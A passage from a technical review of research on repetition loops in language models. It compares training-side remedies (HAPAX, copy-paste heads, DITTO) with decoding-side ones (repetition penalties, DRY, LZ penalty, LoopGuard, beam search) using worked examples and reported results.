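Guan and Huang (2023), in *Mitigating the Learning Bias towards Repetition by Self-Contrastive Training for Open-Ended Generation*, changed the training text more drastically. They built three sets of 20,000 examples from Wikipedia and trained a small GPT-2 model on each. The model trained on ordinary passages looped in 60% of its greedy continuations. The model trained on examples made of 30 unrelated sentences looped in 96%. The third set also used unrelated sentences, but any five in a row shared at most one token, usually the full stop. The model trained on that set looped in 1.7% of cases.

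Although the unrelated sentences had no common topic, they repeated more tokens than the ordinary passages did, which may explain why they made looping worse. In the unrelated sentences, 32% of tokens had appeared in the previous 128, compared with 12.5% in ordinary text.

The drop to 1.7% is strong evidence that loops depend on the training data, because the type of model stayed the same. But training on such data isn't a practical remedy. If "the" can appear in only one of five neighbouring sentences, the text barely resembles English, and a model trained on it can't learn how a passage stays on a subject.

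Guan and Huang suggest that models loop because they rarely learn non-repetitive patterns longer than a sentence. Results from the third training set cast doubt on that as a full explanation. Its sentences were also unrelated, so it contained no such patterns, but the model trained on it hardly ever looped.

### Are repetitive patterns learned first?

Guan and Huang also followed a GPT-2 model through training on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Early on, about 90% of the tokens it predicted had already appeared in the passage, but later it predicted new tokens more often. Its accuracy also improved faster on repeated tokens than on new ones. The researchers conclude that a model learns simple repetitive patterns first.

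Their measure can't distinguish copying from a preference for common words. A model that always predicted "the" would count as repeating itself almost everywhere, because nearly every passage already contains that word. So the early predictions show that the model starts with something simple, which may or may not be copying.

The timing could still matter in practice, because developers often stop training when predictions on unseen text stop improving, to avoid memorisation. In this experiment that point came at about step 1,500, when the model still predicted far more repeats than the real text contained. Further training brought the amount of repetition close to the human level, but by then the model had memorised its training passages and its continuations fitted their prompts poorly.

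In a second experiment, GPT-2 with further training on Wikipedia used context up to about 160 tokens back to predict repeated tokens, but only about 50 tokens back to predict new ones. Current models use far longer contexts, so these distances are out of date. If they have the same imbalance, a longer input would help them repeat earlier material more than it would help them write something new.

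The researchers used the early bias towards repetition in a remedy called self-contrastive training. They kept an early version of the model that repeated too much. Wherever the correct token was new but the early version predicted a repeat, they added four times the early version's scores to those of the model in training. To predict the correct token, the model had to outweigh this added bias. The researchers discarded the early version after training, and the model still resisted repetition.

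With greedy decoding, the share of tokens that repeated one of the previous 16 fell from 41% to 23%, close to the 17% in human text. For the previous 128 tokens, the share fell from 83% to 62%, still well above the 46% in human text. Guan and Huang acknowledge that the model could still loop. In principle, the method spares useful copying because it acts only where the correct token is new, but they didn't test copying on request.

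### Removing the reward for copying

HAPAX, the training method that Şahin and colleagues developed, tests the role of copying more directly. It leaves the text intact but gives the model no training signal for a token that completes an already-seen pair. Take the text "The great auk was flightless. The great auk was hunted." In the second sentence, "great", "auk" and "was" complete familiar pairs, so the model's predictions for them don't count. "Hunted" does count, because "was hunted" is a new pair. If *U* is the set of positions that count, the model minimises

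loss = −(1 ÷ |U|) Σ log P(tokenₜ | all earlier tokens), for t in U

The researchers trained two one-billion-parameter models from scratch on the same text, one with HAPAX and one normally. They showed each model a string of 25 random tokens followed by the same string without its last token, and checked whether it predicted the missing token. HAPAX lowered accuracy by 66%. A stricter version, which also ignored pairs of similar tokens, lowered it by 89%.

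HAPAX doesn't just stop rewarding copying, but in effect teaches the model that copying is wrong. Suppose "flightless" followed "was" earlier in a passage. From then on, a prediction after "was" counts in training only if the next token is a different one. The model therefore does best by avoiding whatever followed the same token before.

The results fit this reading. The HAPAX model's accuracy at repeating Wikipedia passages rose at first and then fell as training went on. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Sahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the paper, also reports that six of the ten heads that most strongly attended to the token to be copied made that token less likely, compared with two in the ordinary model.

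### What HAPAX costs and what it preserves

These are some of the models' accuracy scores, in percent, after five examples in the prompt.

| Task | Ordinary model | HAPAX |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the first of five words | 95.6 | 17.1 |
| Find a person's name in a text | 72.0 | 19.9 |
| Name a musician's instrument | 23.7 | 1.4 |
| Judge whether a text is positive | 64.1 | 15.8 |
| Give a country's capital | 29.6 | 42.3 |
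| Change present tense to past | 54.6 | 78.8 |

The first two tasks require copying from the input. On tasks like these, the HAPAX model did worse in all but one of the cases with a statistically significant difference. On tasks whose answers don't have to come from the input, it did better on 13 of the 22 where the difference was significant.

The middle rows show that avoiding earlier continuations can lower accuracy. The instrument task has four possible answers, so guessing among them at random would be right about 25% of the time, but the HAPAX model was right only 1.4% of the time. The right answer had often already appeared in the examples, and the model seems to have avoided it for that reason. It would probably have the same problem with a table that has "Norway" in forty rows.

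When the researchers removed examples that shared the correct answer, the pattern reversed, and the HAPAX model did better on 26 of the 28 tasks where the two models differed significantly. In judging sentiment, the ordinary model's accuracy fell from 64.1% to 2.8%, while the HAPAX model's rose to 35.4%. Part of the ordinary model's apparent skill had therefore come from copying labels.

HAPAX suggests that a model can learn rules from examples without strong copying. That is encouraging because ablating induction heads in Llama-3.1-8B after training badly damaged this ability. The result also fits the evidence on parallel structures. In an index, the comma after "Dunlin" completes a new pair, so training still covers that part of the template.

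Some evidence suggests that HAPAX also loops less. GPT-4o-mini rated 100 continuations of up to 128 tokens from each model, and labeled 84% of the ordinary model's continuations not fluent, compared with 14% of HAPAX's. In one example, the ordinary model kept repeating "St. Louis" in an obituary. But no one counted the loops, and the better HAPAX continuations were rated only "somewhat fluent", the middle rating.

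### Copying returns when only the heads change

Before settling on HAPAX, Şahin and colleagues tried to suppress the induction heads directly. In one attempt, they penalised attention to the token that followed an earlier match, but the models shifted their attention by one position and kept copying. In another, they reset the weights of any head that became a strong induction head. A 160-million-parameter model then developed about three times as many induction heads as it would have without the resets.

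These failures suggest that as long as copying helps predict the text, training will produce it in another way. The network's structure also contributes. When the researchers gave an untrained model the output of a layer containing previous-token heads, some later heads immediately attended slightly more to the right place, and the highest matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The same heads were among the strongest induction heads at the end of ordinary training, so training appears to build on small tendencies present from the start.

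### Giving copying its own component

Godey and Artzi took the opposite approach and made copying easier. They added a component called a copy-paste head next to the output layer, the part that turns the network's result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The copy-paste head instead gives a weight to each earlier position in the context. If a token occurs in several places, its weights are added together. A gate *g*, between 0 and 1, sets how much the head contributes:

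P(token) = (1 − g) × P(token from the vocabulary) + g × P(token copied from the context)

Suppose the output layer gives "auk" a probability of 0.2, the copy-paste head gives it 0.9, and the gate is at 0.5, which weights the two equally. The final probability is then 0.55. The model learns when to open the gate from ordinary next-token prediction, without labels that mark where to copy.

The researchers trained models of up to 1.7 billion parameters with and without this head. On a short sequence of random tokens shown twice, the rest of the network in models with the head had only four active induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, because the new head did much of the copying they would otherwise do. But the models with the new head copied more accurately, and most predicted the second half almost perfectly even when the sequences were much longer.

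A drop in the number of induction heads therefore doesn't mean a model copies less. In HAPAX, fewer heads came with weaker copying, but here they came with stronger copying. Anyone who uses the heads to judge whether a remedy works also needs to check the model's output.

Better copying also raised average scores on a set of long-document tests by 4.1 points and made the models more accurate at predicting tokens they didn't copy. Much of this gain seems to come from better training of the whole network, because most of it disappeared when the researchers stopped the copy-paste head's training signal from reaching the other layers.

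The gate provides a rare direct measure of how copying changes with length. In documents of up to 16,000 tokens, four times the training length, the average probability of copying rose with position, and the model copied from further back. This increase is not evidence of a fault, because later positions have more text to copy from and perhaps more reason to copy it, and the model's predictions of the text also kept improving.

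The main experiments don't measure repetition loops, but one artificial task comes close because each of its sequences repeats a single symbol. With a vocabulary of 512,000 tokens, an ordinary 135-million-parameter model learned to continue the sequence correctly only 34% of the time, while the version with a copy-paste head learned the task at every vocabulary size. The head might therefore make it easier for a model to continue a loop that has already begun. A developer could try turning the gate down when this happens, but the remaining induction heads might keep the loop going.

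### Penalising repetition directly

Older methods add a penalty for repetition and leave the rest of training unchanged. The basic version of unlikelihood training, from 2020, lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared in the context, even when repeating them is necessary. A stronger version adds a penalty at the level of whole sequences.

Xu and colleagues, who measured self-reinforcement by pasting in copies of a sentence, built a narrower penalty called DITTO. They took a sentence from the training text and repeated it until it filled the model's context of 1,536 tokens. They then trained the model to make each copy less probable than the last. For a token with probability *Pₙ* in the *n*th copy, the loss is

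loss = −log(1 − |Pₙ − λPₙ₋₁|)

The loss is zero when *Pₙ* equals λ times the token's probability in the previous copy. Training treats that previous probability as fixed, so the model can't reduce the loss by changing it. With λ = 0.5, a token that had a probability of 0.8 in one copy should have 0.4 in the next, then 0.2 and 0.1. If it stays at 0.8 in the next copy, the loss is −log 0.6, or about 0.51. Setting λ to 1 would only train the model to keep the probability constant.

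Xu and colleagues mixed this training equally with ordinary training for 10,000 steps. They then gave the models 50 tokens of Wikipedia text and had them generate the next 100 tokens with greedy decoding. The last column shows MAUVE, which measures similarity to human text on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | Duplicate four-word sequences | Duplicate sentences | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.2% | 14.5% | 0.34 |
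| Unlikelihood, tokens | 28.3% | 7.4% | 0.57 |
| Unlikelihood, tokens and sequences | 7.6% | 0.05% | 0.48 |
| DITTO | 22.0% | 2.85% | 0.77 |
| Human text | 1.1% | 0.01% | – |

The stronger version of unlikelihood training removed the most repetition, but its continuations usually had little to do with the prompt. DITTO left more repetition but produced text more like human writing. It also made the model slightly better at predicting real text, lowering perplexity from 25.7 to 24.3, while both versions of unlikelihood training raised perplexity. With top-p sampling, repetition was already close to the human level, and DITTO lowered the share of duplicate four-word sequences only slightly, to 0.98%.

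The researchers also repeated their original experiment with up to 100 copies of a sentence. The probability of the sentence still rose with each copy after basic unlikelihood training, but it fell quickly after DITTO. Further training can therefore reverse self-reinforcement, at least when the test has the same form as the training examples. The unlikelihood result also explains how a method can lower repetition on average without removing the feedback that sustains a loop.

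DITTO seems to preserve some useful copying. In news summarisation, where a model has to carry over names and facts from an article, DITTO with a milder penalty (λ = 0.9) raised a standard score for word overlap with human summaries from 44.1 to 44.4. This is stronger evidence that DITTO does no serious damage than that it helps. The software also separately blocked repeated three-word sequences while generating the summaries. A song that repeats the same line four times in a row would be a harder test, because its text looks just like DITTO's negative examples.

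The more recent method Antidoom (2026), from the company Liquid AI, reportedly cut the loop rate in Qwen3.5-4B from 22.9% to 1%. That would be a far larger reduction than DITTO achieved, although the models, prompts and definitions of a loop probably differ. The loop rate also doesn't measure whether the model can still repeat a table value or a refrain when it should.

### Testing on long, regular inputs

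DITTO's test with 100 copies used identical sentences, so it doesn't show whether the penalty would stop a model from repeating an entry in a list of otherwise different entries. The penalty might not apply there, because the model learned it from whole sentences repeated back to back.

The HAPAX tests used short inputs, mostly 25-token strings and prompts with five examples. The method could work less well on longer, regular text. In a log with a thousand entries, almost every pair of tokens inside a fixed label has already appeared by the second entry, so HAPAX gives the model no practice at writing the label again. If the model has also learned to avoid repeating earlier continuations, it may start to change labels that should stay the same.

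Godey and Artzi tested much longer inputs, including a search for a seven-digit number in up to 64,000 tokens of neutral filler. The copy-paste head raised the score on this test from 14% to 99% in a version of their model whose ordinary attention reached back only 256 tokens. This is strong evidence of better retrieval, but finding the right page number among hundreds of similar ones would be harder than finding one distinctive number in filler.

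GEAR and DeLoop also change the model through training, and their tests come closer to these conditions because they included long numerical filler and logs of tool calls. Neither compared regular input with varied input of the same length. A suitable test for all these methods would use a long table in which some values should repeat and others shouldn't, and would count both the loops and the correct repeats that the model leaves out.

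## What works without retraining the model?

People who can't retrain a model can still change how the software picks each token, what it keeps in the key-value cache, and what goes into the prompt. The simplest change is to raise the temperature, which cut loops by half or more in Chen and Wang's structured runs. But a higher temperature also makes the software pick less probable tokens more often, and in a table of figures those are often wrong. Most other remedies therefore target repeated text specifically.

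### Penalties on single tokens

A model gives every token a score, and the software converts the scores into probabilities. Subtracting *x* from a token's score divides its odds against the other tokens by eˣ. Three common settings lower the scores of tokens that have already occurred:

presence penalty: score − p

frequency penalty: score − p × (number of earlier occurrences)

repetition penalty: score ÷ r, or score × r if the score is negative

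Suppose the comma in the bird index has a probability of 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1. A presence penalty of 0.5 lowers the odds to 60 to 1, which does little harm but would also do little to stop a loop. A frequency penalty of 0.5 subtracts 5 from the comma's logit after ten entries, which lowers its probability to 0.40 even though every entry needs a comma. By the fortieth entry, the probability is close to zero.

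The repetition penalty doesn't build up like this, because it is the same after one occurrence as after a hundred. But it still lowers the score of every separator, line break and label from the second entry onwards. *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* (Ginart, Kodali and colleagues, 2025) points out that if the penalty is set too high, the model can no longer use necessary tokens such as spaces and full stops.

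These penalties could also end a table too soon, because they lower the score of the line break but not that of the end-of-text marker, which hasn't occurred yet. This follows from the formulas, but how often it happens would have to be tested.

A stricter method, n-gram blocking, forbids any token that would complete a sequence of *n* tokens already in the text. Suppose every record in a JSON file contains `"type":`, and the two quotation marks, the word and the colon are separate tokens. Blocking with *n* = 4 forbids the colon in the second record, which makes the file invalid.

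Repetition penalties and n-gram blocking damage more than tables. In tests by Weidmann and colleagues, Llama-3-70B solved 92.1% of a set of school mathematics problems with no remedy, 88.4% with a repetition penalty and 81.2% with n-gram blocking. Human raters who compared answers from a smaller model preferred the formatting with DRY in 64% of cases and with a repetition penalty in 8%. Some raters noted that the repetition penalty had broken bulleted lists.

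Strong penalties can even cause loops. Ginart and colleagues tried a range of settings on QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens before it answers. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the highest repetition penalty led to loops in up to 87% of answers, and the highest frequency penalties in up to 60%. With a frequency penalty, the model repeated one token until the penalty had lowered its score too far, then switched to another token and repeated that.

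### Penalising only the continuation of a match

DRY lowers a token's score only if the token would continue a repeated sequence. At each step, the software checks whether the most recent tokens have occurred together before. If the last *n* tokens match an earlier run, and *n* is at least *L*, the software lowers the score of the token that followed that run:

penalty = λβ^(n − L)

Weidmann and colleagues used λ = 0.8, β = 1.75 and *L* = 2. The table shows the effect on a token that had a probability of 0.99, assuming that no other token has a penalty.

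| Length of the match | Penalty | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| 5 tokens | 4.3 | 0.58 |
| 10 tokens | 70 | practically 0 |

The penalty is small for short matches, which are common in ordinary text, and very large for long ones. Greedy decoding would still choose this token after a five-token match. After a six-token match, the penalty is 7.5 and the token's probability falls to about 0.05.

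DRY doesn't extend a match back past certain tokens, called sequence breakers, and never lowers a breaker's own score. By default, the breakers include the line break, the colon, the quotation mark and the asterisk. This protects the marks that format a list or a table.

### The 2026 trial of DRY

Weidmann and colleagues compared DRY with other methods on three models and nine types of prompt. They measured the suffix-extension rate for runs of at least four tokens. They also included a placebo that changed scores as often as DRY did, but for randomly selected tokens.

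| Method | Suffix-extension rate |
|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.124 |
| Placebo | 0.121 |
| Presence penalty | 0.112 |
| Frequency penalty | 0.097 |
| Repetition penalty | 0.083 |
| DRY | 0.065 |
| n-gram blocking | 0.043 |

The placebo made almost no difference, so DRY's effect comes from matching sequences, not from disturbing the scores in general. In a separate test, DRY also roughly halved the rate in two compressed models with 70 and 120 billion parameters. The figure for blocking is puzzling because the stated setting forbids all repeated four-token sequences, which should bring the rate to zero.

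The rate measures exactly what DRY penalises, so we would expect DRY to lower it. The rate also counts correct repetition. DRY cut it by about half on dialogues designed to provoke loops and on prompts with planted loops, a clear improvement. But it had a similar effect on prompts that called for refrains, names and repeated labels, where some of the lost repetition probably belonged in the answer. Chen and Wang's finding that DRY prevented most requested verbatim repetition supports this concern.

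On prompts for structured formatting, DRY reduced the rate in Qwen2.5-7B from 0.120 to 0.053. Without the breakers the rate fell further, to 0.041, but at 28.4% of steps DRY penalised a token that the format required, compared with 1.2% with them. The breakers are therefore important for output such as tables.

But breakers don't protect the contents of a cell. Suppose a column correctly contains "United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland" twice, and each word is one token. The second time, "Ireland" follows a match of at least seven tokens, so it gets a penalty of at least 13, which divides its odds by about 500,000. The model will almost certainly write something else. "Norway" isn't penalized if it is a single token that directly follows a breaker.

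Weidmann and colleagues found that DRY barely changed Llama-3-70B's score on school math problems, which was 92.0% with DRY, but Chen and Wang found that it harmed mathematical reasoning. School problems have short solutions that reuse few expressions, which may explain the difference.

The trial limited outputs to 256 tokens, so it doesn't show how DRY affects loops that would run for thousands of tokens. DRY also compared only the latest 1,024 tokens, and at that setting it can't discourage a model from copying an index entry that appeared 5,000 tokens earlier. A longer range would cover the entry but also penalise quotations from the whole document.

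### Loops of very short lines

The breakers allow loops of short lines. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (Wang, Zou and Min, 2025) gives a real example from a company that uses a model to explain banking software. The model was writing the code for a flowchart, in which every condition has to end with the line "endif". It wrote the correct closing lines and then kept writing "endif" until it reached the length limit.

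If "endif" is one token, DRY with its default breakers would never penalize this loop, however many times it repeats. Matching restarts from zero after each line break, so "endif" gets no penalty, and the line break that follows it is exempt.

In general, a repeated line of *k* tokens gives a match of at most *k* − 1 tokens, however often it has occurred. The penalty on the last token of a three-token line such as "Dunlin, 38" is 0.8, which hardly affects an established loop. The penalty rises to 4.3 for a six-token line and 70 for an eleven-token line.

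Colons create the same gap within a line. In another loop from the same company, the model repeated the function name "BizCommonUtil:copyProperties". The colon splits this name into two pieces, which may both be too short for a strong penalty, depending on how the model divides the name into tokens.

A user could remove the line break from the list of breakers. The match would then grow with every copy of "endif", and DRY would soon end the loop, but DRY would also start to penalise the regular parts of correct tables. A limit on identical consecutive lines would target this kind of loop more precisely, provided that the user knows how many the output should contain.

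### A penalty borrowed from file compression

Ginart and colleagues based their LZ penalty on the same principle as gzip. At each step, the software compares the last 32 tokens with the 512 before them and calculates how many bits each possible next token would add to a compressed file. It multiplies that number by 0.15 and adds the result to the token's score, so new tokens gain the most because they take more bits to store.

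| Possible next token | Adjustment in bits |
|---|---|
| Doesn't occur in the window | about 17 |
| Occurs *δ* tokens back but doesn't extend a match | log₂ *δ* |
| Extends a match | between −1 and 0 |

Unlike DRY's penalty, this one has an upper limit. The largest difference between two tokens is about 18 bits, or 2.7 after multiplying by 0.15, which divides the odds of the repeated token by 15. A token with a probability of 0.99 would still have 0.87, so greedy decoding would choose it and continue the loop. The penalty must therefore work mainly by steering the model away from a loop before it is established.

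Ginart and colleagues tested QwQ-32B and a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on GPQA and on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, allowing up to 24,000 tokens per answer. The LZ penalty almost eliminated loops, even with greedy decoding, and didn't lower accuracy. With the best repetition penalty, up to about 4% of answers still looped at low temperatures.

These outputs were far longer than those in the DRY trial, so they are better evidence about long loops. But the test covered reasoning, not tables or indexes, and the formula suggests a risk for text with a regular structure. A line break that occurred 8 tokens back in the window gains 3 bits, while a word that isn't in the window gains 17. The line break's odds against such a word fall by a factor of about 8. If all its competitors are new words, its probability drops from 0.99 to 0.92. Greedy decoding would still choose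 the line break, but sampling would choose something else about 8% of the time.

The penalty also needs a fairly precise setting. Ginart and colleagues tried strengths of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 before settling on 0.15, and found 0.1 sometimes too weak and 0.2 sometimes too strong. They expect worse results when a user asks for repetition. Because the comparison covers only about 540 tokens, the penalty can't detect a loop with a longer cycle or discourage copying from further back.

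### Prompts that cause loops

Some remedies change what the model can attend to rather than adjusting the scores. To test one such remedy, Xu and colleagues built LoopBench, two sets of prompts that reliably cause loops.

The first set has 300 prompts, averaging 3,853 tokens. Each contains a long, repetitive transcript of news broadcasts and an instruction to list the people, places and organisations in it as JSON, with the same three fields for every item. The second set has 200 prompts, averaging 5,376 tokens. Each contains a story and instructions to interpret it, correct the interpretation, expand it and start again.

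In one output from the first set, the model went from following a template to repeating one entry, as in the invented bird index. The transcript was about a Chinese balloon over the United States. The model first listed the Pentagon and the State Department, then other parts of the US government, including the Department of Agriculture, which does not appear in the printed extract of the transcript. It repeated some departments and finally wrote "U.S. Air Force Academy" on every line.

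### Removing the loop from the cache

LoopGuard monitors the last 256 tokens of the output for three signs of a loop: few distinct tokens, text that compresses easily, and a run of very confident predictions. When at least two are present and the repetition persists, it deletes most of the key-value cache. It keeps the first 32 tokens, a small sample of the earlier text and some recent tokens, but removes the repeated passage that was sustaining the loop.

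The table gives the share of runs that looped with the full cache and with LoopGuard.

| Prompts | Model | Full cache | LoopGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON lists | Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 1.3% |
| JSON lists | Llama-3.2-1B | 100% | 1.7% |
| Recursive instructions | Qwen3-1.7B | 93.5% | 2.7% |
| Recursive instructions | Llama-3.2-1B | 94.7% | 2.3% |

The timing of the pruning mattered. Pruning the cache constantly still left loops in 79.8% of runs, and pruning triggered by confident predictions alone left them in 35.4%. LoopGuard also had to intervene 4.8 times per run on average. This suggests that the copies in the cache sustain a loop, but that the model tends to start another after they are deleted.

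The size of the reduction depends on the test conditions. Both models are very small, and Xu and colleagues used only greedy decoding, which is especially prone to loops. They didn't compare LoopGuard with sampling or penalties, which might have prevented many of the same loops. The 2,500-token limit also excludes any loop that would have started later.

The definition of a loop also favours LoopGuard, because it uses the same thresholds for distinct tokens and compression that trigger LoopGuard's deletions. The definition misses loops that end before the limit.

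More importantly, Xu and colleagues didn't check whether the JSON lists were correct. After a deletion, the cache holds at most 1,024 tokens, while the average prompt alone has 3,853. The model therefore loses most of the transcript and may finish its list early because it no longer has the remaining names. With the recursive prompts, LoopGuard shortened the average output to about 1,400 tokens, even though the instructions were to keep going.

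Xu and colleagues tested LoopGuard's accuracy on questions that require facts from several documents. It scored 53.6, compared with 50.5 for the full cache. Answers to such questions are usually short, and LoopGuard can't intervene in the first 64 tokens, so the gain is unexplained and the test provides little evidence about the effect of deletions during a long answer.

A correct table could trigger LoopGuard too, because it may have few distinct tokens, compress well and be easy to predict. Deleting the repeated rows would then remove the model's record of how far it had got. Agents often redo finished work when the harness removes the record of it, and a model writing a table might similarly repeat rows it had already written.

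### Choosing between several outputs

Wang and colleagues, who described the "endif" loop, tested remedies in the company's system, which processes banking transactions in batches of 20 and makes many requests to the model for each batch. With greedy decoding, 17 of 22 batches contained a loop, and the average batch took 92 minutes instead of the usual 28.

Besides the "endif" lines and the repeated function name, the model sometimes produced a third kind of loop, an endless list of business rules. In the printed example, the numbering stays correct, but rules 17 to 22 repeat the content of rules 11 to 16, and rule 23 starts the cycle again.

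The most effective remedy was beam search, which develops several outputs at once. At each step, the software extends every candidate and keeps the five with the highest total log-probability:

total = Σ log P(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens)

With beam search alone, 6 of 10 batches still looped, but none of 20 did when a setting called early stopping was also on. Early stopping ends the search as soon as five candidates are complete. A looping candidate can have a high total score, because the model gives each new copy a probability near 1, which barely lowers the score. But the loop never ends, so it can't be one of the five. Without early stopping, the software may keep extending the loop in search of a higher score.

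Twenty batches without a loop are encouraging but don't prove that the rate of looping is zero. If one batch in ten still looped, there would be a 12% chance of seeing none in 20. The reported average time with beam search is also inconsistent, at 27.8 minutes in the results and 33.2 in a separate analysis. Five candidates need about five times as much memory for the key-value cache as one, which could be a serious problem with long documents.

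A presence penalty of 1.2 stopped the repeated business rules in all 30 test cases. Two tests without the penalty had produced 4 and 9 loops in 30 cases, so the rate varied by chance. The penalty didn't work for the function names or the "endif" lines. It subtracts the same amount no matter how often a line has occurred, which may be too little for a short line that the model has become almost certain to repeat.

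### Splitting the input

Several experiments support using shorter inputs, although they didn't test splitting the input as a remedy for loops. Fang and colleagues found less copying when a problem had less filler around it. Du and colleagues got better answers when a model first recited the relevant facts and then worked from those alone. Both studies used problems that need only a few facts, so they don't show what happens when someone splits an index into parts and asks a model to process every entry.

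For long outputs, splitting the work across several requests may limit the damage from a loop without making one less likely to start. In the earlier example of a 300-line index, the chance of at least one repeat stays at about 45% if the model writes the index in ten requests of 30 lines each. But a loop then spoils at most 30 lines, and the next request starts without the repeated lines in its context. A retry also only has to regenerate 30 lines instead of 300.

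Splitting can cut an entry in two or separate a column from the heading that explains it. If the parts depend on one another, the model may also repeat earlier work that is no longer in its context. Including the heading in each part and passing on a short list of completed entries should help, but this too needs testing.

### Removing duplicates and varying the format

LlamaIndex removes excess spaces and line breaks, which is a sensible precaution because those characters carry little information, but the company gives no success rate. Removing whole duplicate entries is riskier because two identical lines in a ledger may record two separate payments. Replacing the duplicates with one line and a count is safer, if the output doesn't have to reproduce the original.

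Removing repetition from the solved examples in a prompt can remove a source of error, but it can also take away useful information. Yan and colleagues found that a model favoured an answer that appeared in most of the examples, so a more balanced selection reduces that bias. Şahin and colleagues found that an ordinary model's accuracy at judging sentiment collapsed when they removed examples that shared the correct answer. Neither experiment measured loops.

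The evidence for varying the format is weaker. In Yan and colleagues' experiment, varied labels made the model less likely to follow the format, and users often want the opposite. The advice to vary an agent's log rests only on practitioners' experience. Gumaan did test replacing a failed call with a description, but that changes the log's content as well as its form.

Asking for prose instead of a table might also help, but Chen and Wang's comparison of the two didn't keep the content the same. Researchers could test this with LoopBench by giving a model the same transcripts and asking for JSON in one case and sentences in the other. Removing the repeated passages from half of the transcripts would also test the effect of duplicates.
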